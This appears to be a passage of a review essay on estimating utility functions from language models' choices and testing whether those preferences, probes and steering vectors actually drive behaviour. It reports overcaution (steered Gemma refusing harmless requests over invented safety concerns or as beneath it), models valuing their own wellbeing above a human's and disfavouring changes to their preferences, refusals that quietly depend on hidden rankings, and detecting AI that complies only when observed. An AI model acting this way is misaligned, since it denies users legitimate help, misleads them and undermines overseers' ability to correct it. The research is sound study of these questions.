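Outside the laboratory, the analyst may see only the AI's choices. With at least four options, the analyst can then almost always recover both sets of utilities, but can't tell which belongs to the user, because exchanging u and v and replacing α with 1 − α leaves every probability the same. An AI that follows its user three quarters of the time therefore looks the same as one that follows her a quarter of the time, with the user's and the AI's preferences swapped. Suleymanov hopes to compare α inside and outside the laboratory to detect AI systems that comply only under observation. This would require some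 other way to tell which utilities are the user's, such as her choices in the laboratory.

Suleymanov contrasts his approach with research on the inside of neural networks, but his model includes a substantial claim about what produces an AI's choices. A behaviorist can accept v as a description of what the AI would choose with no user, although Suleymanov assumes that nobody observes those choices. Marketing researchers use the same kind of formula for a population with two groups of customers, so the formula doesn't require a conflict between an AI and its user. An assistant that misunderstood half of its instructions might produce the same data.

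The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found also affects Suleymanov's definition of an adversarial AI, which is one whose utility v(x) is proportional to 1/u(x), where u is the user's utility. An AI with the user's preferences and a Boltzmann planner with the sign of β reversed would choose exactly the same way.

### Training toward consistency

Andrews proposes penalties for a model's inconsistent answers and doesn't try to discover its goals. Developers could use the penalties as test scores or in training, but he reports no training run of his own.

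One penalty is for incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a 60 percent chance and no rain a 50 percent chance. Someone who bets against both at those prices, with half a unit staked on each bet, gains 0.05 whatever the weather. No other way of dividing the unit guarantees more, so the penalty is 0.05. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits the model's answers. For choices between bundles of goods, Andrews suggests a penalty of 1 minus Afriat's index. A third penalty is for beliefs and utilities that don't fit together. Developers can calculate all three without knowing the right answers, and they can generate as many test questions as they like. Andrews would also count it as a violation if a model's choices changed inconsistently when someone reworded the question.

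Andrews says that coherence doesn't guarantee good behavior, since a model could have well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function that are both terrible. It doesn't guarantee interesting behavior either. A model that spent every budget entirely on tea would score perfectly, because a utility function that counts only tea fits its purchases. Training for coherence could even remove useful gaps in a model's preferences. An agent with the gaps Thornley wants might choose Y when it could have had an improved version of X, and later choose plain X when it could have had Y. These choices violate the generalized axiom, so the penalty would push developers to close the gap.

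Andrews assumes very little about what a preference is. His theorems show only that some objective fits a model's answers. He recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. The preferences could therefore belong to the role and change with it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines a model's stated beliefs with utilities estimated from its choices, and also states explicitly that its methods describe observable behavior and not the mechanisms behind it.

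## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Researchers can collect a hundred thousand choices from a single language model and repeat any of them as often as they like, whereas economists have to rely on the purchases a shopper happens to make. Several groups have estimated utility functions for language models from such choices, and one of them concludes that the models have values of their own.

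### From answers to utilities

Most of these researchers use the same method. They describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and ask the model which it would prefer, telling it to answer with one letter. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they record how often it picks each outcome. They then fit a random-utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying somewhat from one occasion to the next. In the version that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

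P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the mean utility of a kayak is 1 higher than that of a coffee mug, and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. The square root of the summed variances is then 1, so the model should pick the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent of the time. A gap of 1/2 would give 69 percent, and a gap of 2 would give 98 percent.

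The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve, the same one that Boltzmann rationality gives for two options. Researchers often state its utilities in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. If x is d points above y, the probability of choosing x is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 97 percent for a gap of 600 points.

Researchers test the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes left out of the fit. This test rules out utilities that fit the choices only because each occasion's options count as distinct outcomes, but it does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, in which every utility has the opposite sign and the model tends to pick the outcome with the lower utility.

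### Consistency and scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's formula to 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, they asked about roughly 9,000, ten times in each order. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome the model would favor in 92.0 percent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random.

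The fit was better, and preference cycles were rarer, for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples were cycles, while coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of them. More capable models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text.

Later studies of newer models have found similar consistency. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to compare every possible pair of 144 teaching scenarios and found that 99.78 percent of triples were free of cycles. The high figure is less surprising given that he wrote the scenarios in sets of three, in which one followed a teaching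 principle, one was neutral and one violated it. Many of Mazeika and colleagues' pairs must also have been easy to compare, since almost any ranking puts the kayak above the asteroid.

Their results on lotteries are harder to explain away. Thurstone's formula measures the gap between two outcomes by how reliably the model chooses one over the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it by the odds an agent accepts, and mathematically the two scales need not agree. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The discrepancy was smaller in more capable models. The same trend appeared, though less regularly, when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of a future election.

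### Lives, probes and retraining

Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare how models value lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people (N) from each country and fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. The same method implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

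A weak preference can produce a ten-to-one exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and the square root in Thurstone's formula is 1. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46. But if we offered the model equal numbers of lives, it would choose the Japanese ones only 68 percent of the time. The ratio is large because this hypothetical model hardly responds to the number of lives. That would be a serious defect in a model that makes such decisions, but it isn't the same as caring ten times as much about one nationality as about another.

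Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside several models with public weights. For each model, they trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. In the smallest model the probe did little better than chance, but in a model with 70 billion parameters it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is better evidence for mentalism than the choices alone, because the probe's prediction for each outcome doesn't depend on what the model compares that outcome with.

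The probe's success still isn't evidence that the model uses this information to choose. Arghal and colleagues could read a map of the maze in their model, but overwriting the map in one layer didn't change the model's moves. The probe might also have found something other than the model's own preferences, such as how good most people would think the outcome is.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They had a larger model simulate citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, six for each question, and recorded their votes on pairs of outcomes. They then trained a small Llama model to give the same answers. Its agreement with the majority vote on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, and its political leanings became less pronounced.

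They describe this as reshaping the preferences that underlie behavior, in contrast to methods that change only outputs. But the training worked on outputs, since it rewarded the right letter in a forced choice. The held-out questions were new pairs drawn from the same 373 outcomes, so the result shows that the model learned a ranking of those outcomes rather than a separate answer for each pair. We can't tell from this whether that ranking replaced an earlier inner state or only the model's earlier way of answering such questions.

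### Neutral answers and order effects

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because it had to choose. They asked it to compare pairs of the same eleven countries on a scale. GPT-4o still favored some countries over others when the scale had four points and no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" for every pair once they added a neutral midpoint.

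These two results are compatible. A model that takes the neutral answer when it can, and otherwise picks a country, satisfies the weak axiom, because its choices fit a ranking with the neutral answer at the top. A person who thinks it wrong to rank lives by nationality might answer the same way, and might still have a slight bias that appears only when they are forced to choose. So the forced choices are some evidence about GPT-4o, but a description of its values based on them alone would omit the neutral answer, which it gives whenever it can.

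Khan and colleagues found many other effects of this kind in five models. In one experiment, they asked the models opinion questions from international surveys, and reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters, and the ratings changed when the models had to give their reasons first.

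In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages of programming work. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. However, the variations all kept the forced choice between two outcomes, while Khan and colleagues often changed the kind of answer the model could give. The rankings seem fairly robust to how a forced choice is worded and much less robust to replacing it with another kind of question.

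The order of the options also matters. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent, and they count such cases as an even split, which makes the utilities fit better.

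At least two other explanations are possible. The model may favor whichever option comes first strongly enough to hide a small preference. Or it may have no preference across a range of amounts. If it also answered "A" in both orders at $2,500, it couldn't be indifferent at both amounts, assuming it prefers more money to less. It would then have the kind of preferential gap that Thornley wants to build into AI agents. Averaging the two orders gives an even split in all three cases, so we can't tell from a good fit which explanation is right.

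### Choosing a task and doing it

A model that picks the kayak doesn't receive one, so its choice is hypothetical. Economists call preferences reported in answer to hypothetical questions stated preferences, and contrast them with revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices that have consequences. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure revealed preferences by making 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose.

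In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, each model chose between two versions of a task, the longer with twice as many items as the shorter. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. A model that picks the shorter version might just be avoiding long answers, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required about the same amount of text. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

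In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. Twenty were "leisure" questions. To produce these, the researchers let models write essays on topics of their choice, then had a model invent a question that each essay might answer. Nearly every model favored the leisure questions over every other type, often by hundreds of Elo points. The models tended to avoid requests for product recommendations or ethical judgments, and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

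The word "leisure" suggests that the models want a rest from work, which goes beyond the evidence. The leisure questions differed from the others both in subject and in being written by a language model, although Wang and colleagues tried to make them sound like real Quora questions. It would be useful to know whether models still favored the leisure questions when the practical questions were also written by a language model.

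The third experiment offered the models realistic tasks from different occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. To save money, the researchers cut the answers off after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Models often favored an option because it was listed first, or because it was listed second, so Wang and colleagues added a term for position to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a bias of 200 Elo points, a model choosing between two equally attractive tasks takes the one in the favored position 76 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points on the occupational tasks, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times for every time it chose the second.

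This complicates their main result on coherence. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). But Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the models' raw choices, without correcting for the position effect. If the order of the options was random, a model that always took the first one would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, just as coin tosses would. When they excluded the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. For the occupational tasks, the same kind of exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be chance.

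Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, arguing that cyclical choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is true if the options are the tasks themselves, but if the options are "the first task" and "the second task", a model that always takes the first is consistent, like Shah's agent that always takes the option labeled "A". The figures without the biased models seem more informative about whether capable models have clearer preferences about tasks.

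### Whether a written answer is a choice

Wang and colleagues don't count every decision in a story as a choice. In a 2025 study, Gu, Wang and Han asked a model to imagine controlling a runaway trolley and decide whether to divert it, and they called the result a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the case was hypothetical and that the model had no reason to think it faced a real decision.

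They also class the 2025 results of Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck as stated preferences. That study tested models through trade-offs in an artificial game. The AI player tries to earn points but is penalized, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum, so it has to settle for fewer points to avoid the penalty. Such a trade-off can show how much an outcome matters, which a simple ranking cannot, but both the points and the shutdown in this game are fictional.

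A behaviorist might reply, correctly, that writing "A" is behavior whatever the question, but this leaves open what the model chose. Thoma's condition is that we describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. If the model doesn't expect to receive anything, then its options were two answers to a question about kayaks and mugs. Its answer can still be evidence of what it would do if someone really offered it the kayak, as a survey can be evidence of what people would buy, but that requires a further inference.

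A model's choices aren't hypothetical just because it acts by writing text. When a coding agent writes a command to delete a file, the file is deleted. Whether a choice is hypothetical depends on whether the consequence follows and whether the model represents it as following. Wang and colleagues' experiments meet the first condition and probably the second, since the model does the task immediately after choosing it. It is uncertain whether doing one task rather than another matters to the model beyond the choice itself.

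### Costs of a wrong diagnosis

Choices under uncertainty give a stricter test, because the same utilities have to explain what a model does at many different probabilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (at two settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In separate questions, they asked each model how probable an illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Then they looked for the disutilities of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

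Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of illness | Diagnose it | Rule it out | Defer | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule it out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose it |

The fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 percent of decisions, depending on the model, while the costs that the models reported matched only 24 to 60 percent. The fitted costs had an advantage because they came from the same decisions, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the models' descriptions of their own priorities.

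These figures suggest only moderate coherence, in contrast to the 92 percent that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, but the two tests are quite different. Mazeika and colleagues fitted two numbers for each of 500 outcomes and predicted choices between two options. Yamin and colleagues used three options and only three costs, which had to combine with the model's stated probabilities exactly as expected utility theory requires.

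They also found that the fitted costs were unstable. In some settings, the models deferred almost every time. When the researchers added a model's own earlier probability estimate to the question, the model became more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferring rose. The model had made that estimate from the same information, so an agent with fixed costs should have had little reason to change its decisions. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the fitted costs in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

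### What a good fit supports

For a behaviorist, a utility function that predicts held-out choices is a real discovery about a model's dispositions, because it could have failed to predict them, as it does when the answers are random. Researchers can also use it to predict the model's answers to thousands of questions that nobody has asked. These predictions are reliable only for questions of the same kind, and Khan and colleagues' results show that a change as small as offering a neutral option can make them unreliable. Wang and colleagues' results support a more useful prediction, about which work a model will choose to take on.

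A mentalist can add that a single ranking of 500 outcomes probably has a common source in the model, since it would be strange for the model to learn separate rules for more than a hundred thousand pairs. But that source need not be what the model wants. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as Joe Biden and as more than 30 other political figures and party averages, and computed utilities from its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Nobody would conclude that the model wants what each of these politicians wants, since it can give these answers by having learned how different people rank outcomes.

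The answers the model gives without such an instruction might come from the same ability, applied to the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. The preferences would then belong to the role, a possibility that Andrews's advice to test each role separately allows for. A functionalist could still count them as the model's own if the state behind them guides the model's behavior whenever it plays the assistant, including when nobody asks it to rank anything.

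## Whether fitted utilities guide what language models do

If the traveler wants to see Cardiff more than Bangkok, her preference should affect more than her answers to an economist. For instance, she should be willing to work longer hours to pay for a trip to Cardiff than for one to Bangkok. A mentalist about language models has to make similar predictions. If a model's fitted utilities describe a real preference, they should help predict what the model does when it isn't asked to rank options, and changing the inner state they describe should change its choices.

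### Working for a preferred prize

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities that predicted seven models' held-out choices well, then used the outcomes in those choices as prizes to test whether the models wrote better for outcomes they ranked higher. They told a model that it was entering an essay competition and that, if its essay won, a sponsor would fund something, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas. The model then wrote a short essay on a topic such as replacing street parking with bike lanes. Other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each comparison paired a text written for a prize from the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for a prize from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing either prize.

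We can work out what a utility maximizer would do here. Suppose careful work raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent and costs the model 0.2 units of utility. Careful work is then worthwhile if

(0.7 − 0.5) × u(prize) > 0.2,

where u(prize) is how much better the prize is than no prize. A model for which the pandas are worth 2 and a cockroach is worth 0.5 should take care over the essay for the pandas, since 0.4 is more than 0.2, but not over the essay for the cockroach, since 0.1 is less.

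The models did nothing of the kind. The judges found a winner in 3,865 of 8,400 comparisons, and the text written for the preferred prize won about half the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Which text's wins are counted | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | High-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
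| Appeal for maximum effort or none | Appeal for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful prize or no prize | Harmful prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

Each comparison about effort used two texts written for the same prize, health care at a children's hospital. One of the harmful prizes was research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for such prizes, and Zhou and Ackerman removed those refusals before the judging.

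A behaviorist can accept that a utility function fitted to a model's answers about outcomes doesn't describe the quality of its writing, because she can treat the two as separate patterns of behavior. She only has to give up some predictions, such as that a model will do worse work when the beneficiaries belong to a nationality it ranks low. A mentalist has to explain why the mental state she attributes to the model affected its choices but not its work.

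### Why the prizes made no difference

The models could have tried harder on the writing tasks, since an appeal for effort led to longer texts with a richer vocabulary and, in essays, deeper arguments. Ackerman and Zhou chose writing because the models seemed unable to try harder on standard tests of science, math and coding. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's forum post about the study, reports that even the strongest appeal didn't raise scores on those tests. But an appeal for effort is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. The result shows that models can write better when told to, but not that they can do so because they judge a prize to be worth the effort.

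Some evidence suggests that consequences alone can improve a model's work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages before tasks given to five older models. Promising a $1,000 reward had mixed effects. Threatening a loss of money made the answers longer, and in every model except Llama it improved effort and performance more than the promise did. Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session, and they correlated with the quality of its work at between 0.33 and 0.41.

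When a reader raised this study, Ackerman replied that a model's rating of its motivation may be a forecast of how well it will do, whereas he and Zhou kept the task the same and changed only the prize. Such forecasts could explain why the ratings correlate with quality. They don't explain the effect of the threatened loss, because the task stayed the same there too.

Another possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, and so had no reason to work harder for any prize. Ackerman doubts this because harmful prizes, offered in the same kind of prompt, did affect the writing. This isn't very convincing, since a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons may write worse whenever they come up, whether or not it thinks anyone will fund them. He also says that when models reasoned in writing before answering, they took the offer at face value much more often than they expressed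 suspicion. That is better evidence, although the main experiments ran with such reasoning switched off. When Zhou and Ackerman switched it on for the essays, the prizes still had no effect. The prompt also told the models to focus solely on the topic, so an obedient model might have ignored the prize for that reason.

A model could also rank the pandas above the cockroach, believe the offer, be able to write better, and still not be motivated to do so. If preferences are judgments, as Bradley holds, the model would have a preference that it fails to act on, whereas on Hausman's view, which ties preferences to choice, it would have no such preference. Arguments about misaligned goals depend on something closer to Hausman's notion, because a ranking that affects a model only when someone asks about it gives the model no reason to resist shutdown or deceive its developers.

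The simplest explanation is that the model has no preference and answers questions about outcomes by predicting what a helpful assistant would say, much as it can predict what Bernie Sanders would say. This fits the failure of the prizes well. Ackerman thinks we should assume that models lack desires until someone finds evidence otherwise.

However, the test may be too demanding. Ackerman had no human comparison group, so we don't know whether a professional translator who cares about pandas would translate a passage better to help them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behavior only weakly, while measures of intention to do a particular thing predict it much better. A model's ranking of countries and animals may also be a poor predictor of how carefully it writes about bike lanes.

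### Advice, refusals and test scores

Some kinds of behavior are closer to the original ranking. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed leading models to compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they then had the models help users with requests involving the same recipients.

When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice closely matched their own rankings, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would mean the same order). When a user wanted to divide $100,000, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. The close match for pairs is less impressive because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are very similar questions. When asking about pairs, the user also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models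 to rely on their own rankings.

The refusals are more informative because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the recipient's rank. For the quarter of recipients they ranked highest, they almost always said the choice was personal. For the lowest quarter, they gave that reason only 51 to 61 percent of the time and more often said they had to stay neutral. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that it depended on the model's ranking.

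Even so, the ranking may not have caused the refusals. A model might both rank some recipients low and avoid discussing them because they are more controversial than others.

Slama and colleagues then gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient high, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In one model, for example, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, no model showed an effect, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

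Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs help, or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce a consistent ranking and little else. The difference matters for safety because a suppressed preference could reappear in a model with weaker helpfulness training, while a shallow association would probably have little effect anywhere. Their experiments can't distinguish the two. In either case, a behaviorist can use the fitted ranking to predict a model's recommendations very well, its refusals fairly well and its accuracy hardly at all.

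Models' choices in games also differ from the preferences they show in standard tests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when playing strategic games than when answering one-off questions designed to measure preferences.

### Changing the inner state

None of these comparisons shows whether an inner ranking causes anything. To find out, researchers can steer a model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a vector, to its internal activity while it processes a text. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models tend to split money equally, and that adding a vector or hiding the social context could shift these choices.

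Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built a vector from a model's own choices. They had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity at the end of the request. For Gemma, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics left out of the training.

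Mazeika and colleagues' probes might have measured how good most people would think an outcome is. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by changing what the model preferred while keeping the tasks the same. When they told the model "You adore cheese", it chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks changed in step with the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model was playing, to make the character love or hate a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe identified the matching task among 50.

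They then steered Gemma with the probe's direction, which they call the preference vector, adding it at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. As the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of trials in which Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

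This is much like raising the stored figure for Bangkok in the booking program that computes utilities. It also largely answers Clarke's objection that functionalists can count any collection of brain states as a utility, because researchers can change one component by itself and many different choices change with it. A behaviorist can accept the vector as a tool for predicting and controlling choices, since she never denied that dispositions have causes. But she can no longer say that the utilities are only a summary of Gemma's choices, unless she holds that the state they helped researchers find is not part of what "utility" means.

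The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen, and Gilg and colleagues can't fully rule out that the vector makes a task stand out rather than attractive. The vector also had odd effects outside of choices between tasks. Strong negative steering led Gemma to refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, as one might expect if everything had become less appealing, but strong positive steering led it to turn down ordinary work as beneath it.

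*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a related direction in models' internal activity. Training a model to pick a particular word over others raised that word's value along this direction. Steering along it also changed how confident models sounded and how often they backtracked. This suggests that the state that registers a preferred option also affects how a model works through a task, which is the kind of wider role that mentalists look for.

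*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) addresses the worry that a steering vector only draws attention to an option. Berg and Kaiser derived their vector from passages expressing good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. A model first described repeated visits to two "zones" with meaningless names. They then ran the finished conversation through the model again, applying the vector only during the visits to one zone. With the steering off, they asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was the same whatever the steering, so only the stored results of the model's earlier processing could affect its choice. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favor the steered zone, and negative steering made it favor the other one. When they asked which zone it would rather avoid, the effect reversed in those five models,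 which would not happen if the vector only made a zone more noticeable.

One model, OLMo-2-32B, could also be given the same test at earlier stages of training. The effect was nearly absent before the model had any training as an assistant. It appeared mainly while the model was learning from pairs of better and worse answers, although the vector hardly changed. Training seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices.

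Berg and Kaiser then gave this model tools to apply or remove the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It removed strong negative steering on about 35 percent of turns, compared with 7 percent for random vectors and 4 to 5 percent for positive steering. But it didn't seek out positive steering. It switched on the strongest positive steering in 13.5 percent of conversations, not reliably more than the 10 percent in conversations where it had not been steered before.

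Zhou and Ackerman found a similar imbalance, in which harmful prizes made the writing worse but good ones did not improve it. When the gap in utility between two prizes was largest, the preferred prize won 57.3 percent of the time, but Ackerman attributes this to models writing worse for policies they ranked very low. We may therefore learn more from fitted utilities about what a model will avoid than about what it will work for. Training could be the reason, because developers teach models to refuse harmful requests and to handle all others equally well.

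Together, the steering experiments make it hard to argue that models have no inner evaluations, but they don't show that these evaluations motivate effort. One could test whether they do by applying the preference vector to the words that describe the pandas and checking whether the essay improves. If the vector changed which prize Gemma picked but not how well it wrote, Gemma would have an inner ranking without the motivating force that people's desires usually have.

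### The network and its personas

A mentalist also has to say whose preferences these are. Language models can play many characters, which researchers call personas, and the helpful assistant is only the default. Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to play several personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man who enjoys other people's suffering. Each persona ranked the tasks differently, and the cruel persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15).

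A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the cruel persona's utilities, with a modest correlation of 0.24. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would have had a negative correlation. The assistant's preference vector also controlled the choices of all six personas tested. On average, the share of trials in which a persona chose the steered task went from about 5 to about 95 percent. Steering could even make the cruel persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the vector doesn't simply make Gemma play its persona more faithfully.

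Gemma therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to represent what is good from the point of view of whichever character it is playing. Berg and Kaiser found something similar in three models when they rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them instead of the model. Steering during Maya's visits affected the model's own choice of zone about as much as steering during its own visits had. Models also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would favor the one with positive steering. They appear to have treated the hidden state as a fact about the zone, available to anyone, rather than as a memory of how they had felt.

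If the preferences belong to the network, we would expect some ranking to persist through all its personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of the single agent that people sometimes imagine behind a model's personas. They examined the errors their probes made on personas other than the ones they were trained on. The errors leaned toward the persona that a probe had been trained on, and the assistant was no more of a common center than several other personas were. They found no trace of a single agent's preferences, though this doesn't prove that there is no such agent.

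The other answer is that the preferences belong to the persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that personas correspond to stable regions in the space of a model's internal states, each with its own beliefs, values and traits. The assistant could then have lasting preferences, since the model returns to the assistant's region by default in each new conversation. This answer fits the evidence better, but it implies that preferences are easy to replace. When someone tells the assistant that it adores cheese, it is unclear whether the assistant has acquired a new taste or a different persona has replaced it.

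It also isn't clear that personas always share machinery. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of telling it to act like one, neither persona's probe predicted the other's utilities. The correlation was −0.10 for the assistant's probe on the sadist and 0.05 for the sadist's probe on the assistant. They don't know whether the training or the larger model explains the different result.

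A behaviorist can avoid asking whose utilities she is measuring by fitting a separate utility function for each prompt, one for Gemma as the assistant and another for Gemma as the mathematician. But to predict what a model will do with a new prompt, she still has to decide which prompts to group together. A developer has a similar problem if the assistant ranks lives by nationality. She can retrain it and check that its answers have changed, but she would also need to test the model's other personas, which may or may not draw on the state she altered.
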